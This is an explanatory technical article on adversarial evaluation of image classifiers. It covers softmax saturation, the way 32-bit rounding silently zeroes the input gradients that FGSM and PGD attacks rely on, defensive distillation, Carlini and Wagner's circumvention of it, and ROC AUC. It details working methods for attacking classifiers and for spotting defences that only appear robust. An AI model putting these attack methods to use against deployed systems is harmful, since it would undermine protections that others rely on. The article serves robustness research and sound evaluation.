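# Softmax saturation, vanishing gradients and misleading confidence metrics in adversarial evaluation

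## Classifiers, gradient attacks and ROC AUC

Adversarial evaluation tests a machine-learning model on inputs that someone has deliberately altered to make it fail. Much of the work concerns classifiers, which assign each input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. An evaluator makes small changes to inputs that the classifier gets right, counts how many it then gets wrong, and reports the result as a measure of robustness. That count depends on how well the evaluator searched for changes that cause errors, and the usual search relies on derivatives computed through the classifier. Evaluators often also report the ROC AUC, which measures how well a classifier's scores rank its cases.

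### Logits, softmax and the loss

A neural-network classifier produces one raw score per class, the logit. Suppose that for some photograph the logits are 4 for "panda", 2 for "bear" and 1 for "raccoon". The largest logit decides the label, so the answer is "panda", and the logit gap (the largest logit minus the second largest) is 2. Logits can take any value, including negative ones, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, write it with an adjustable temperature T, normally set to 1:

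pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i, and the sum runs over all the classes. At T = 1 the three exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so "panda" gets 54.6 / 64.7 = 0.844. This probability of the predicted class is the classifier's confidence. Other temperatures give other confidences from the same logits:

| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 | at T = 2 |
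|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 4 | 0.980 | 0.844 | 0.629 |
| Bear | 2 | 0.018 | 0.114 | 0.231 |
| Raccoon | 1 | 0.002 | 0.042 | 0.140 |

Raising the temperature above 1 makes the class probabilities more even, and they approach equality as it grows. As the temperature falls towards zero, the probability of the top class approaches 1. The order of the classes never changes, so temperature has no effect on accuracy, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that a higher temperature always makes a classifier's output more uncertain, and that no other linear rescaling of the logits preserves every predicted label. Two classifiers whose logits differ only by a constant positive factor predict the same label for every input, so the same altered inputs fool them both, however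 different their confidences are.

Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average cross-entropy loss, the standard measure of how wrong an output is. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class. At T = 1, it is −ln 0.844 = 0.17 if the photograph shows a panda and −ln 0.114 = 2.17 if it shows a bear.

Cross-entropy also falls when a network becomes more confident in an answer that is already correct. In the panda example, halving the temperature cuts the loss from 0.17 to 0.02 without changing the answer. Guo and colleagues observe that once a network labels nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the loss further just by becoming more confident. Mattei and Loureiro show that if a network classifies every example in a set correctly, the loss on that set keeps falling as the temperature drops to zero. Training therefore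 normally produces high confidence, which need not match accuracy. For one 110-layer network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes, Guo and colleagues measured an average discrepancy between confidence and accuracy of 16.5 percentage points. Dividing all its logits by one well-chosen temperature reduced the discrepancy to 1.3 points.

### Adversarial examples

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates adversarial examples with two pictures of a panda that look identical to humans, one of which a network labels correctly and the other incorrectly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*.

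A definition of adversarial examples must limit how much the input can change, because otherwise replacing a picture of a panda with one of a bear would count as fooling the classifier. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) starts with an input x that the classifier correctly labels as class c, a distance measure, and a limit ε. An adversarial example is any valid input within distance ε of x for which the largest logit belongs to a class other than c. For images, a common distance measure is the largest change to any single pixel value, written ℓ∞ ("L-infinity"). With ε = 0.01 and pixel values between 0 and 1, an attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than 0.01.

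Random changes as small as those in an adversarial attack do little harm. Szegedy and colleagues tested a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Deliberately chosen changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero, while larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused no errors.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use a linear model to explain why adversarial changes have more effect than random ones. Each logit in this model is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the gap between two logits is also a weighted sum. If an attacker moves each of n pixels by ε in the direction that favors the wrong class, and the weights in that sum have average size m, the gap shifts by ε × m × n. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, ε = 0.01 and an illustrative average weight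 size of 0.5 give a shift of about 3.9, enough to overturn a logit gap of 2. Random changes mostly cancel because they raise the gap about as often as they lower it. Real networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same attack to work.

### FGSM and PGD

In a linear model the weights show which way to move each pixel. In a neural network the input gradient does this job: it is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each pixel, and a computer can obtain it with one pass forward through the network and one pass back. The attack that Goodfellow and colleagues built on it, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM, takes a single step:

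1. Compute the loss for the input x and its true label y.
2. Compute the input gradient.
3. Add ε to every pixel whose derivative is positive, and subtract ε from every pixel whose derivative is negative.

The fast gradient sign method computes x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)), where L is the loss and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the input. The sign function discards the size of each derivative, so a tiny derivative changes a pixel by ε, just as a large one does. If a derivative is exactly zero, the sign function returns zero and the pixel doesn't change. In practice, implementations then clip the pixel values to the valid image range.

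Goodfellow and colleagues tested networks on MNIST images altered by FGSM with ε = 0.25, a large change that still leaves the digits readable. One network mislabeled 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% on its mistakes.

FGSM trusts the gradient at the starting point for the whole distance, although the gradient of a real network changes along the way. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, stress that its design goal was speed, not the best possible adversarial example. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack in this form:

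1. Start from a random point within distance ε of the original input.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction of its derivative's sign.
4. If any pixel has ended up more than ε from its original value, or outside the valid range, set it back to the nearest allowed value. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

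The name says "descent" although the attack climbs: it raises the loss, which amounts to descending on the loss with its sign reversed.

### Robust accuracy and the limits of a failed attack

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of initially correct inputs that the classifier gets wrong after the attack. Mądry and colleagues report how robust accuracy changes when only the attack improves. They trained their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, on adversarial examples generated by PGD to make it harder to fool. Each colour value could change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The success rates below are calculated from their accuracies, assuming that no attack corrected an answer that was wrong before.

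| Attack | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | – |
| FGSM | 56.1% | 36% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% | 43% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% | 48% |

An evaluator who used only FGSM would have overstated this network's robust accuracy by at least ten points. Each figure in the accuracy column is an upper bound on robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly under every permitted change, and a better attack can only lower that bound.

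A successful attack produces a specific altered input, and anyone can check that the classifier mislabels it. A failed attack shows only that the inputs it tried didn't fool the classifier. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 colour values, and if each may take 17 values (its own, and up to 8 higher or lower), there are about 10 to the power 3,780 permitted images. Twenty steps of PGD visit 21 of them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls robustness a "negative goal" because it means that no attack works, including those that nobody has tried. Mathematical proofs can sometimes settle whether any permitted change to a particular input would fool the classifier, but mostly for networks designed with such proofs in mind.

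There is evidence for trusting PGD more than this counting suggests, but it holds only if the gradient is informative. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they granted that isolated points with higher loss might exist. But if the gradient were zero everywhere near an image, all 100,000 runs would stay where they started, and their final losses could cluster just as tightly. Later results also weaken the case for PGD. Croce and Hein ran a fixed combination of four attacks on more than 50 published models and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but a couple of them, in 13 cases by more than 10%.

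FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks, which need the network's parameters to compute the gradient. A black-box attacker lacks the parameters and has to work from the network's outputs for chosen inputs or build adversarial examples on a substitute network. Examples built on a substitute often fool the target too, but less reliably. When Mądry and colleagues ran seven-step PGD on a separately trained copy of their CIFAR-10 network and tested the original on the resulting examples, accuracy fell to 64.2%, compared with 50.0% under direct attack. Examples built on a copy with ordinary training barely lowered accuracy, leaving it at 86.0%. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box evaluation because a model that truly withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less.

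### The ROC curve and the area under it

Accuracy depends only on the final labels, but many uses of a classifier depend on its scores, for instance when a hospital wants the most suspicious scans read first. Suppose every case is either positive or negative, and higher scores are meant to indicate positives. If we label every case that scores at or above some threshold as positive, the true positive rate is the share of actual positives that reach the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that do. Lowering the threshold from above the highest score to the lowest score raises both rates from 0 to 1. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes, and ROC AUC is the area under that curve.

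Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, interpret the area under the ROC curve (AUC) as the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. It can be computed by comparing every positive with every negative. A pair counts 1 if the positive scores higher, ½ if the two tie and 0 if the negative scores higher, and the AUC is the average over all pairs. In their example, a reader rated brain scans of 51 patients with disease and 58 without on a five-point scale. The resulting 2,958 pairs give an AUC of 0.893.

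Six scores are enough to do the sum by hand. Let three positives score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three negatives 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2:

| | Negative, 0.7 | Negative, 0.3 | Negative, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Positive, 0.7 | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Positive, 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The nine entries add up to 7.5, so the AUC is 7.5 / 9 = 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1. A value of 0.5 means that the scores carry no ranking information, as when they are random or all the same. A value of 0 means that every negative outranks every positive, so flipping the sign of the scores would raise the AUC to 1.

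ROC AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all six scores leaves the AUC at 0.83, but a classifier that answers "positive" above 0.5 now calls every case negative, so its accuracy drops from four in six to three in six.

Two measurement errors can distort adversarial evaluation. When one class dominates the softmax output, the computed input gradient can be zero or wrong, so FGSM and PGD fail and a fragile classifier gets a high robust accuracy. When an attack has driven accuracy close to zero, a ROC AUC computed from the classifier's confidences can no longer reflect the classifier's performance in some cases.

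## How a dominant class removes the input gradient

FGSM and PGD both follow the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss. For an input with true class y, the loss is −z_y + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is the negative logarithm of the softmax probability written out. As before, ∇ stands for the derivatives with respect to the pixels. The first term of the loss contributes −∇z_y. The second contributes Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ, because differentiating the logarithm of the sum gives each class its own softmax probability as a weight. Collecting the terms for class y leads to the form that Croce and Hein use:

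∇ₓL = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, with the sum running over the other classes

A step along this gradient lowers the true logit and raises the others. The probabilities add up to 1, so the weight on lowering the true logit, 1 − p_y, equals the total weight on raising the others.

With only two classes the weights are the same number, and the formula shrinks to

∇ₓL = p_other · ∇(z_other − z_y), where p_other = 1 / (1 + e^m) and m = z_y − z_other

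As long as the classifier is right, m is the logit gap, and it affects only the length of the gradient. The direction depends on how each pixel changes the difference between the logits, which is what an attacker needs to know. The factor p_other is 0.12 at a gap of 2, 0.0067 at 5, and 0.000045 at 10. Each further unit of gap divides it by about 2.7. In exact arithmetic, p_other never reaches zero, so an attack that used only the signs of the derivatives would work equally well at any gap.

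The gradient shrinks only for inputs that the classifier gets right, which are the ones an attack has to change. If the classifier is confidently wrong, p_y is close to 0, the weights are close to 1 and the gradient has its full length. The same happens when an attacker targets a particular wrong class and lowers the loss for that class, because its probability starts near 0.

### Where 32-bit arithmetic fails

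Computers store fractional numbers in floating point, as a sign, a fixed number of significant binary digits and a power of two from a limited range. The common 32-bit format has 24 significant binary digits. Just above 1, neighbouring numbers are 2⁻²³ apart, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, so adding something much smaller to 1 has no effect. Near zero the spacing is much finer, and the format can hold numbers as small as about 10⁻³⁸ at full precision.

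Software libraries subtract the largest logit from all the logits before they compute softmax. This leaves the probabilities unchanged and prevents overflow, since the exponential of any number above 88.7 is too large for the 32-bit format. The dominant class then contributes exp(0) = 1 to the sum, and in the two-class case the other class contributes e^−m, where m is the gap between the two logits. The software therefore computes p_y as 1 / (1 + e^−m) and p_other as e^−m / (1 + e^−m). As m grows, p_y rounds to 1 well before p_other rounds to 0.

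The first fails when 1 + e^−m rounds to 1. Because arithmetic units round to the nearest available number, this happens once e^−m is less than 2⁻²⁴, half the spacing above 1. Taking logarithms gives m > 24 ln 2 = 16.64. In *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Maaz (2026) derives the general threshold, which is b ln 2 for b significant bits. Past it, p_y is exactly 1, so the weight p_y − 1 is exactly 0 and the true-class term disappears from the gradient. The other term remains because p_other is still about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and it is still accurate because its numerator is never added to 1.

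The rounded value is very accurate as a probability. Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2019), in *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*, proved tight error bounds for softmax computed with this shift and judged it safe to include the 1 in the sum when computing softmax. Returning 1 instead of 0.99999998 is an error of two parts in a hundred million. But subtracting 1 from the rounded value gives 0 instead of −0.00000002, which is an error of 100%.

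The computed gradient is now p_other · ∇z_other, when it should be p_other · ∇(z_other − z_y). An attack that follows it raises the other logit, even where the same change raises the true logit faster. If ∇z_other = −∇z_y, losing the true-class term halves the gradient but leaves every sign unchanged. Otherwise, some pixels can move the wrong way. The true-class term is also inaccurate just below the threshold gap of 16.64, where 1 + e^−m rounds up to the next floating-point number above 1 and makes the term almost twice as large as it should be. At a gap of 10, the rounding error in that term is at most about 0.1%.

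The second expression fails by underflow, when e^−m is too small to store. The smallest normal 32-bit number, meaning the smallest stored with full precision, is 2⁻¹²⁶, which corresponds to a gap of 126 ln 2 = 87.3. Smaller values, called subnormal numbers, are stored with fewer significant digits. The smallest of these is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, which corresponds to a gap of 149 ln 2 = 103.3. Some systems replace subnormal numbers with zero because handling them can be slow. On those systems, p_other becomes exactly zero beyond a gap of about 87, and on others beyond about 103, which makes both terms of the input gradient zero.

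These figures are for the derivatives at the logits. The backward pass multiplies those derivatives by the network's weights, which can move them above or below the limit. Averaging the loss over 1,000 images also divides each image's gradient by 1,000, so the gradient reaches the limit at a logit gap 6.9 units smaller.

### Other number formats

The same derivation works for any number format. The thresholds below are logit gaps for two classes and follow from the format parameters that Blanchard and colleagues list. *When Attention Goes Blind* (Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues, 2026), a study of underflow inside language models, gives the same limits of 92.19 for bfloat16 and 103.28 for 32-bit numbers.

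| Format | Significant bits | True-class term lost above | Gradient zero above (subnormals flushed) | Gradient zero above (subnormals kept) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, bfloat16 | 8 | 5.5 | 87.3 | 92.2 |
| 16-bit, half precision | 11 | 7.6 | 9.7 | 16.6 |
| 32-bit, single precision | 24 | 16.6 | 87.3 | 103.3 |
| 64-bit, double precision | 53 | 36.7 | 708.4 | 744.4 |

The two 16-bit formats divide their bits differently between range and precision. Half precision has a narrow range, so its gradient becomes zero soon after the true-class term does. Bfloat16 has the range of a 32-bit number but a third of the significant digits. If a program computes the loss in bfloat16, the true-class term becomes zero at a confidence of 99.6%, which many ordinary classifiers reach, while the rest of the gradient stays nonzero up to a gap of about 90.

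With more than two classes, the sum contains one small exponential for each of the other classes, so the true-class term, which disappears first, can last until a slightly larger gap. For ten classes with nine equal runners-up, it disappears at a gap of 16.6 + ln 9, or 18.8. The gap at which the whole gradient becomes zero stays the same, because each exponential underflows separately.

*Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) analyses the same problem for attacks but describes only one threshold, the one in the last column, and treats rounding errors below it as minor. The difference arises because the paper writes the gradient with every logit expressed as a difference from the largest one. For a correctly classified input, this multiplies the true-class term by zero whether or not p_y has been rounded. The gradient is algebraically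 the same, but the standard PyTorch routine evaluates p_y − 1 directly, so an evaluator who uses it does encounter the range in which the gradient's direction is wrong.

Yu and Xu also measured the logit gaps of three published defences on CIFAR-10. In two of them, no gap exceeded 10. In the third, most exceeded 103 and many ran into the thousands, where even 64-bit arithmetic returns zero. They conclude that extra precision only postpones the failure and takes a lot of computing time. When they ran PGD in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, the measured robust accuracy hardly changed, but they used one of the two networks with small gaps, where there was little error for extra precision to correct.

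### A two-pixel example

Take an image with two pixels, x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, and a classifier with no hidden layers:

- z_y = s · (4x₁ + x₂)
- z_other = s · (x₁ + 2x₂)

The constant s multiplies both logits, so it changes the classifier's confidence but not which class it predicts. At the original image, the logits are 2.5s and 1.5s, which differ by s. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.3.

The difference z_other − z_y is s · (−3x₁ + x₂), so the right attack lowers the first pixel and raises the second. That gives the image (0.2, 0.8), with logits of 1.6s and 1.8s, and the classifier is now wrong. This holds for every value of s. One FGSM step in 32-bit arithmetic, however, gives three different results:

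| s | Exact gradient | Computed gradient | Image after the step | z_y − z_other after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (−0.0014, +0.00045) | (−0.0014, +0.00045) | (0.2, 0.8) | −2 |
| 20 | (−1.2 × 10⁻⁷, +4.1 × 10⁻⁸) | (+4.1 × 10⁻⁸, +8.2 × 10⁻⁸) | (0.8, 0.8) | 32 |
| 110 | (−5.6 × 10⁻⁴⁶, +1.9 × 10⁻⁴⁶) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 110 |

At s = 10 the gradient is small but correct, and the attack succeeds. At s = 20 the computed gradient no longer includes the term for z_y. It is 20 · p_other · (1, 2), the gradient of the other logit alone, which is positive for both pixels. Brightening both pixels raises the other logit from 30 to 48 but the true logit from 50 to 80, so the attack makes the classifier more confident in the right answer. At s = 110 the attack doesn't change the image.

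More steps don't help at s = 20 if PGD starts at the original image, because every step leads towards the same corner. Random starts help because about four in ten starting points within the permitted square have a gap below 16.6, and from there the gradient is correct and leads to a misclassified image. At s = 110, fewer than 6% of starting points do. An attack with many restarts can therefore partly recover from this failure, and its success depends on how large the gaps are compared with the distance the attacker may move.

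### Which attacks tolerate a tiny gradient

PGD uses only the sign of each derivative, so even a derivative of 10⁻⁴⁰ moves a pixel by the full step, but a derivative of exactly zero leaves the pixel unchanged. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports exact zeros at the first step of PGD on images of ballot marks.

An attack that adds the gradient multiplied by a fixed step size fails much earlier. With a step size of 0.01 and s = 10, twenty steps move the first pixel by less than 0.0003, out of an allowed 0.3. With s = 20, even the exact gradient would give a change of about 10⁻⁹, which is too small to alter a 32-bit pixel value of 0.5.

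Attacks that limit the overall length of the change often divide the gradient by its length, which restores a useful step size. But computing the length requires squaring each derivative, and the square underflows at roughly half the gap at which the derivative does. For a derivative equal to p_other, the square underflows at a gap of about 44 if the system flushes subnormals to zero and about 52 if it keeps them.

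Some attacks use optimisers such as Adam, a standard method for training networks. These divide each derivative by a running estimate of its typical size plus a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. The step has its normal size when the derivative is much larger than the constant, but shrinks with the gradient when the derivative is much smaller, because the constant then makes up most of the divisor. For a steady derivative equal to p_other, the step falls to half its normal size at a gap of ln(10⁸) = 18.4, and to 1% at a gap of 23.

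### Softmax Collapse and its repair

The disappearance of the true-class term is called Softmax Collapse. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) introduced the name in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, a study of grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. Their main task was addition modulo 113. They found that once a network has all its training examples right, the training updates align strongly with the direction that scales up its logits. Eventually the sum of the exponentials rounds to the largest one. The loss and the true-class gradient then become exactly zero, and the network stops improving on new examples.

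"Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability" reports three tests of this explanation. Improvement stopped earlier in training with 32-bit arithmetic than with 64-bit. Setting the true-class gradients to zero by hand stopped it in much the same way. Replacing softmax with StableMax, a variant that uses a slower-growing function instead of the exponential, let networks generalise in settings where they otherwise failed to.

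*Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines the gradients that remain after collapse, whereas Prieto and colleagues focused mostly on the one that disappears. Normally the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits sum to zero, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. After collapse the sum is positive, and training slowly drifts in a direction that should have no effect on the loss. Liu and colleagues attribute sudden spikes in the training loss to this drift. The spikes vanished when they converted the logits to 64-bit numbers before computing the loss and left the rest of the network in 32-bit. They put the 32-bit threshold at 23 ln 2, about 16, because they use the full spacing between 1 and the next larger number, although rounding to nearest calls for half of it.

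In an attack, this conversion would help less than the 64-bit row of the table suggests. The gradient at the logits would be correct up to a gap of 36.7. Beyond that, the true-class term would be missing again, and the remaining term would still become zero near a gap of 103 when it was passed back to the 32-bit network.

In October 2026 three researchers at Google DeepMind published a direct repair. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, rewrite the true-class derivative. The standard code computes 1 / (1 + e^−m) − 1, and theirs computes the equal quantity −e^−m / (1 + e^−m). The small number now stands in the numerator, so it survives even if the denominator rounds to 1. For the cross-entropy loss the steps are:

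1. Subtract the true logit from all the others.
2. Add up the exponentials of these differences, leaving out the true class. Call the sum S.
3. Compute the loss as ln(1 + S) with a library function, log1p, that stays accurate for tiny S.
4. Obtain the true-class derivative as minus the sum of the other derivatives.

(The published code also subtracts the largest difference before step 2, in case the classifier is wrong and an exponential would overflow.)

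For the logits 9, −9 and −9 with the first class true, the standard code returns a loss of zero and a true-class derivative of zero. The exact values are about 3 × 10⁻⁸ and −3 × 10⁻⁸, and the repaired code returns them. The repair relies mainly on log1p, which Blanchard and colleagues recommended in 2019 for computing the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, for the same reason.

Barron and colleagues report only tests of training. On addition modulo 31 in 32-bit arithmetic, networks trained with the standard loss averaged 94.3% test accuracy, while those trained with the repaired loss averaged 100%. In bfloat16, the averages were 93.3% and 100%. On a harder task, a² + b² modulo 97, a spike cut the standard version's accuracy from 61% to 23%, while the repaired version reached 85%. They also fixed a second bug, which affects networks trained to copy another network's probabilities. They acknowledge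 that such extreme gaps are uncommon in standard large-scale training.

Maaz tested standard PyTorch and the first published version of the repair by generating thousands of random logit lists and checking whether the derivatives of each softmax probability add up to zero. Standard PyTorch in 64-bit arithmetic soon failed, with logits 0 and 37, just past the predicted threshold of 36.7. The repair returned "not a number" instead of a gradient for some extreme logits. Barron and colleagues have since corrected their code, and explain that an AI agent introduced the error while simplifying the code for publication. An ordinary classifier's logits would hardly ever trigger the error, but the masks that language models use to hide later words do.

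No one appears to have published a test of the DeepMind repair in an adversarial attack. The closest work, *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), instead rescales the logits before softmax and runs PGD with the result. The DeepMind repair's effect can still be predicted from the arithmetic. In the two-pixel example, it should restore the correct signs at s = 20, and the attack would succeed. At s = 110 it would change nothing, since e^−110 underflows before any formula can use it. For 32-bit PGD, it should extend the range of usable gradients from a gap of 16.6 to somewhere between 87 and 103. That would help with moderately saturated networks, but not with the CIFAR-10 defence whose gaps run into the thousands.

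### Vanishing gradients in deep networks

"Vanishing gradient" usually refers to a different problem, which arises in training networks with many layers. The backward pass multiplies the gradient by one factor per layer. If most of these factors are below 1, the product shrinks with depth, and the layers nearest the input barely learn. Network designers counter this with shortcuts that carry the signal past some layers.

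Saturation removes the gradient at the output, before the backward pass reaches any layer, so even the two-pixel classifier, which has no depth, loses its gradient. The logits remain very sensitive to the input. At s = 110, the derivatives of z_y are 440 and 110, but the softmax weights that multiply them are zero, so shortcuts between layers can't restore the gradient.

Saturation also explains how a network can train well and still leave an attack without a usable gradient. Early in training, few examples are saturated, and each update averages over many examples, so those the network still gets wrong supply a gradient. A zero gradient on an example the network already classifies correctly with near-certainty usually does little harm, because the network has little left to learn from it. But an attack happens after training and has to change the network's answer on exactly that example.

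## Defensive distillation and other deliberately saturated networks

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (November 2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed defensive distillation, a training method that makes a network extremely confident. The attacks they tried almost stopped working against networks trained this way, and no one published the reason until about eight months later.

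### How defensive distillation works

Hinton and colleagues had introduced distillation as a way to shrink networks: a small network learns to reproduce the class probabilities of a large one. Papernot and colleagues gave both networks the same size, since they wanted robustness and not compression. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network on the ordinary labels with the softmax temperature set to a high value T, such as 20 or 100.
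2. Run every training example through this network at temperature T and record the class probabilities, known as soft labels. A badly written 7 might get the soft label "60% seven, 40% one".
3. Train a second network with the same architecture on the soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Use the second network with the temperature set back to 1.

Papernot and colleagues expected the soft labels to discourage overconfident predictions during training and make the network's output change more gradually with its input. They showed that, for fixed logits, the derivatives of the softmax probabilities shrink as T rises. They intuitively expected this lower sensitivity to survive step 4, because resetting the temperature doesn't alter the network's weights, but left a formal analysis to future work.

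Training at a high temperature T makes the logits larger. The loss depends only on the logits divided by T, so the distilled network needs logits T times as large as an ordinary network's to reach the same probabilities. If an ordinary network gives the panda photograph logits of 4, 2 and 1, a network trained at T = 100 would need logits of 400, 200 and 100 to give "panda" the same probability during training. Step 4 removes the division but leaves the logits unchanged, so the gap between the two largest logits is now 200, far above the gap of about 103 at which a 32-bit cross-entropy gradient is exactly zero.

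The finished network is also no smoother than an ordinary one. With two classes, its probability for the true class is 1 / (1 + e^−Tm), where m is the logit gap that an ordinary network would have. This curve is almost flat over most of its range, but at the decision boundary, where m is zero, it is T times as steep as the ordinary curve.

### The fall in attack success

Papernot and colleagues tested their networks with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), a targeted attack that tries to get an image classified as one particular wrong class. It uses the derivatives of the network's outputs to find the pixels that help most, sets them to an extreme value and repeats, stopping after 112 changes if it hasn't succeeded. They tried each of the nine wrong classes for 100 MNIST digits and 100 CIFAR-10 photographs, for a total of 900 attempts per network.

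| Training | Successful attempts, MNIST | Successful attempts, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distillation, T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Defensive distillation never lowered accuracy on unaltered images by more than 1.4 percentage points, and the finished network ran as fast as before. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) added results for FGSM on MNIST. With ε = 0.3, the attack's success rate dropped from 88.03% on an ordinary network to less than 1.5% on one distilled at T = 100.

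With hindsight, the 2015 paper already contained the explanation. Papernot and colleagues measured the average size of the input derivatives for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. This average was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8 images without distillation and for 7,908 images with distillation at T = 100. Their 32-bit arithmetic could barely represent numbers that small, but they took the tiny derivatives as evidence of a smoother classifier.

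They also reported that an attacker had to change an average of 14.08% of the pixels in an MNIST image, up from 1.55%. JSMA's limit of 112 pixels is 14.3% of the image, so the higher figure probably reflects attempts that reached the limit. It is weak evidence of how far away the nearest adversarial example was.

### Carlini and Wagner's diagnosis

Papernot and colleagues had written that it was "not clear" how an attacker who knew about the defence could adapt to it. Carlini and Wagner described a way in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* in July 2016. They retrained the MNIST networks and found that the mean L1 norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) was 5.8 for the ordinary network and 482 for the one distilled at T = 100, about 83 times as large.

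Carlini and Wagner fixed the attack by dividing the logits by 100 before softmax whenever it computed a gradient. This reverses step 4, but only in the attacker's calculation. Images found this way also fool the network at T = 1, because temperature doesn't affect the predicted class. With this and two smaller changes to JSMA, the attack produced the chosen wrong class in 96.4% of cases and altered 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded in 86% of cases and altered 45 pixels. They warn that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because they had adjusted the attack to suit distilled networks.

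The failure of the original JSMA needs a separate explanation. As first published, JSMA took its derivatives at the logits, where softmax can't shrink them. (Papernot and colleagues told Carlini and Wagner that they had switched to the softmax outputs for their distillation tests.) Yet the logit version failed on distilled networks too. For each pair of pixels it computes two numbers:

- α, the effect of changing the pair on the target class's logit
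- β, the summed effect on all the other logits

JSMA considers only pairs of pixels for which α, the effect on the target's logit, is positive and β, the total effect on the other classes' logits, is negative. It picks the pair with the largest value of −αβ. This rule gives every class the same importance, including those with no chance of winning. Suppose changing a pair would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's by 15, with no effect on the others. The change would bring the target closer to winning, but JSMA would reject it because β is positive.

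The much larger logits in a distilled network can't fully explain why distillation magnifies this flaw, although Carlini and Wagner attribute the effect to them. Multiplying every logit by 100 also multiplies α and β by 100, which leaves their signs and the ranking of the pixel pairs unchanged. The distilled network must also differ from the ordinary one in how its unlikely classes respond to the pixels, which Carlini and Wagner didn't measure. Their repair works whatever the cause, because softmax at T = 100 gives unlikely classes too little weight to block useful changes.

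### The logit-difference loss

Dividing by T requires the attacker to know T, or at least to guess a suitable value. The same two researchers removed that requirement in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, where they compared seven losses for a targeted attack. The one they chose leaves softmax out altogether:

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of zᵢ − z_t , −κ )

Here t is the target class and zᵢ is the logit of class i for the altered image x′. The inner maximum is the largest logit among the other classes. Subtracting the target's logit from it gives a positive number while another class has the highest logit and a negative number once the target does. The constant κ sets the margin by which the target's logit should exceed the others, and at κ = 0 the attack stops at the decision boundary. The attack minimises the size of the change plus c times f, and searches for a suitable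 constant c.

Until the target logit leads by the required margin, the gradient of f is ∇z_rival − ∇z_t. In a two-class problem, this gradient points in the same direction as the exact cross-entropy gradient but lacks the factor that shrinks as the logit gap grows. Multiplying the logits by 100 makes this gradient 100 times as long.

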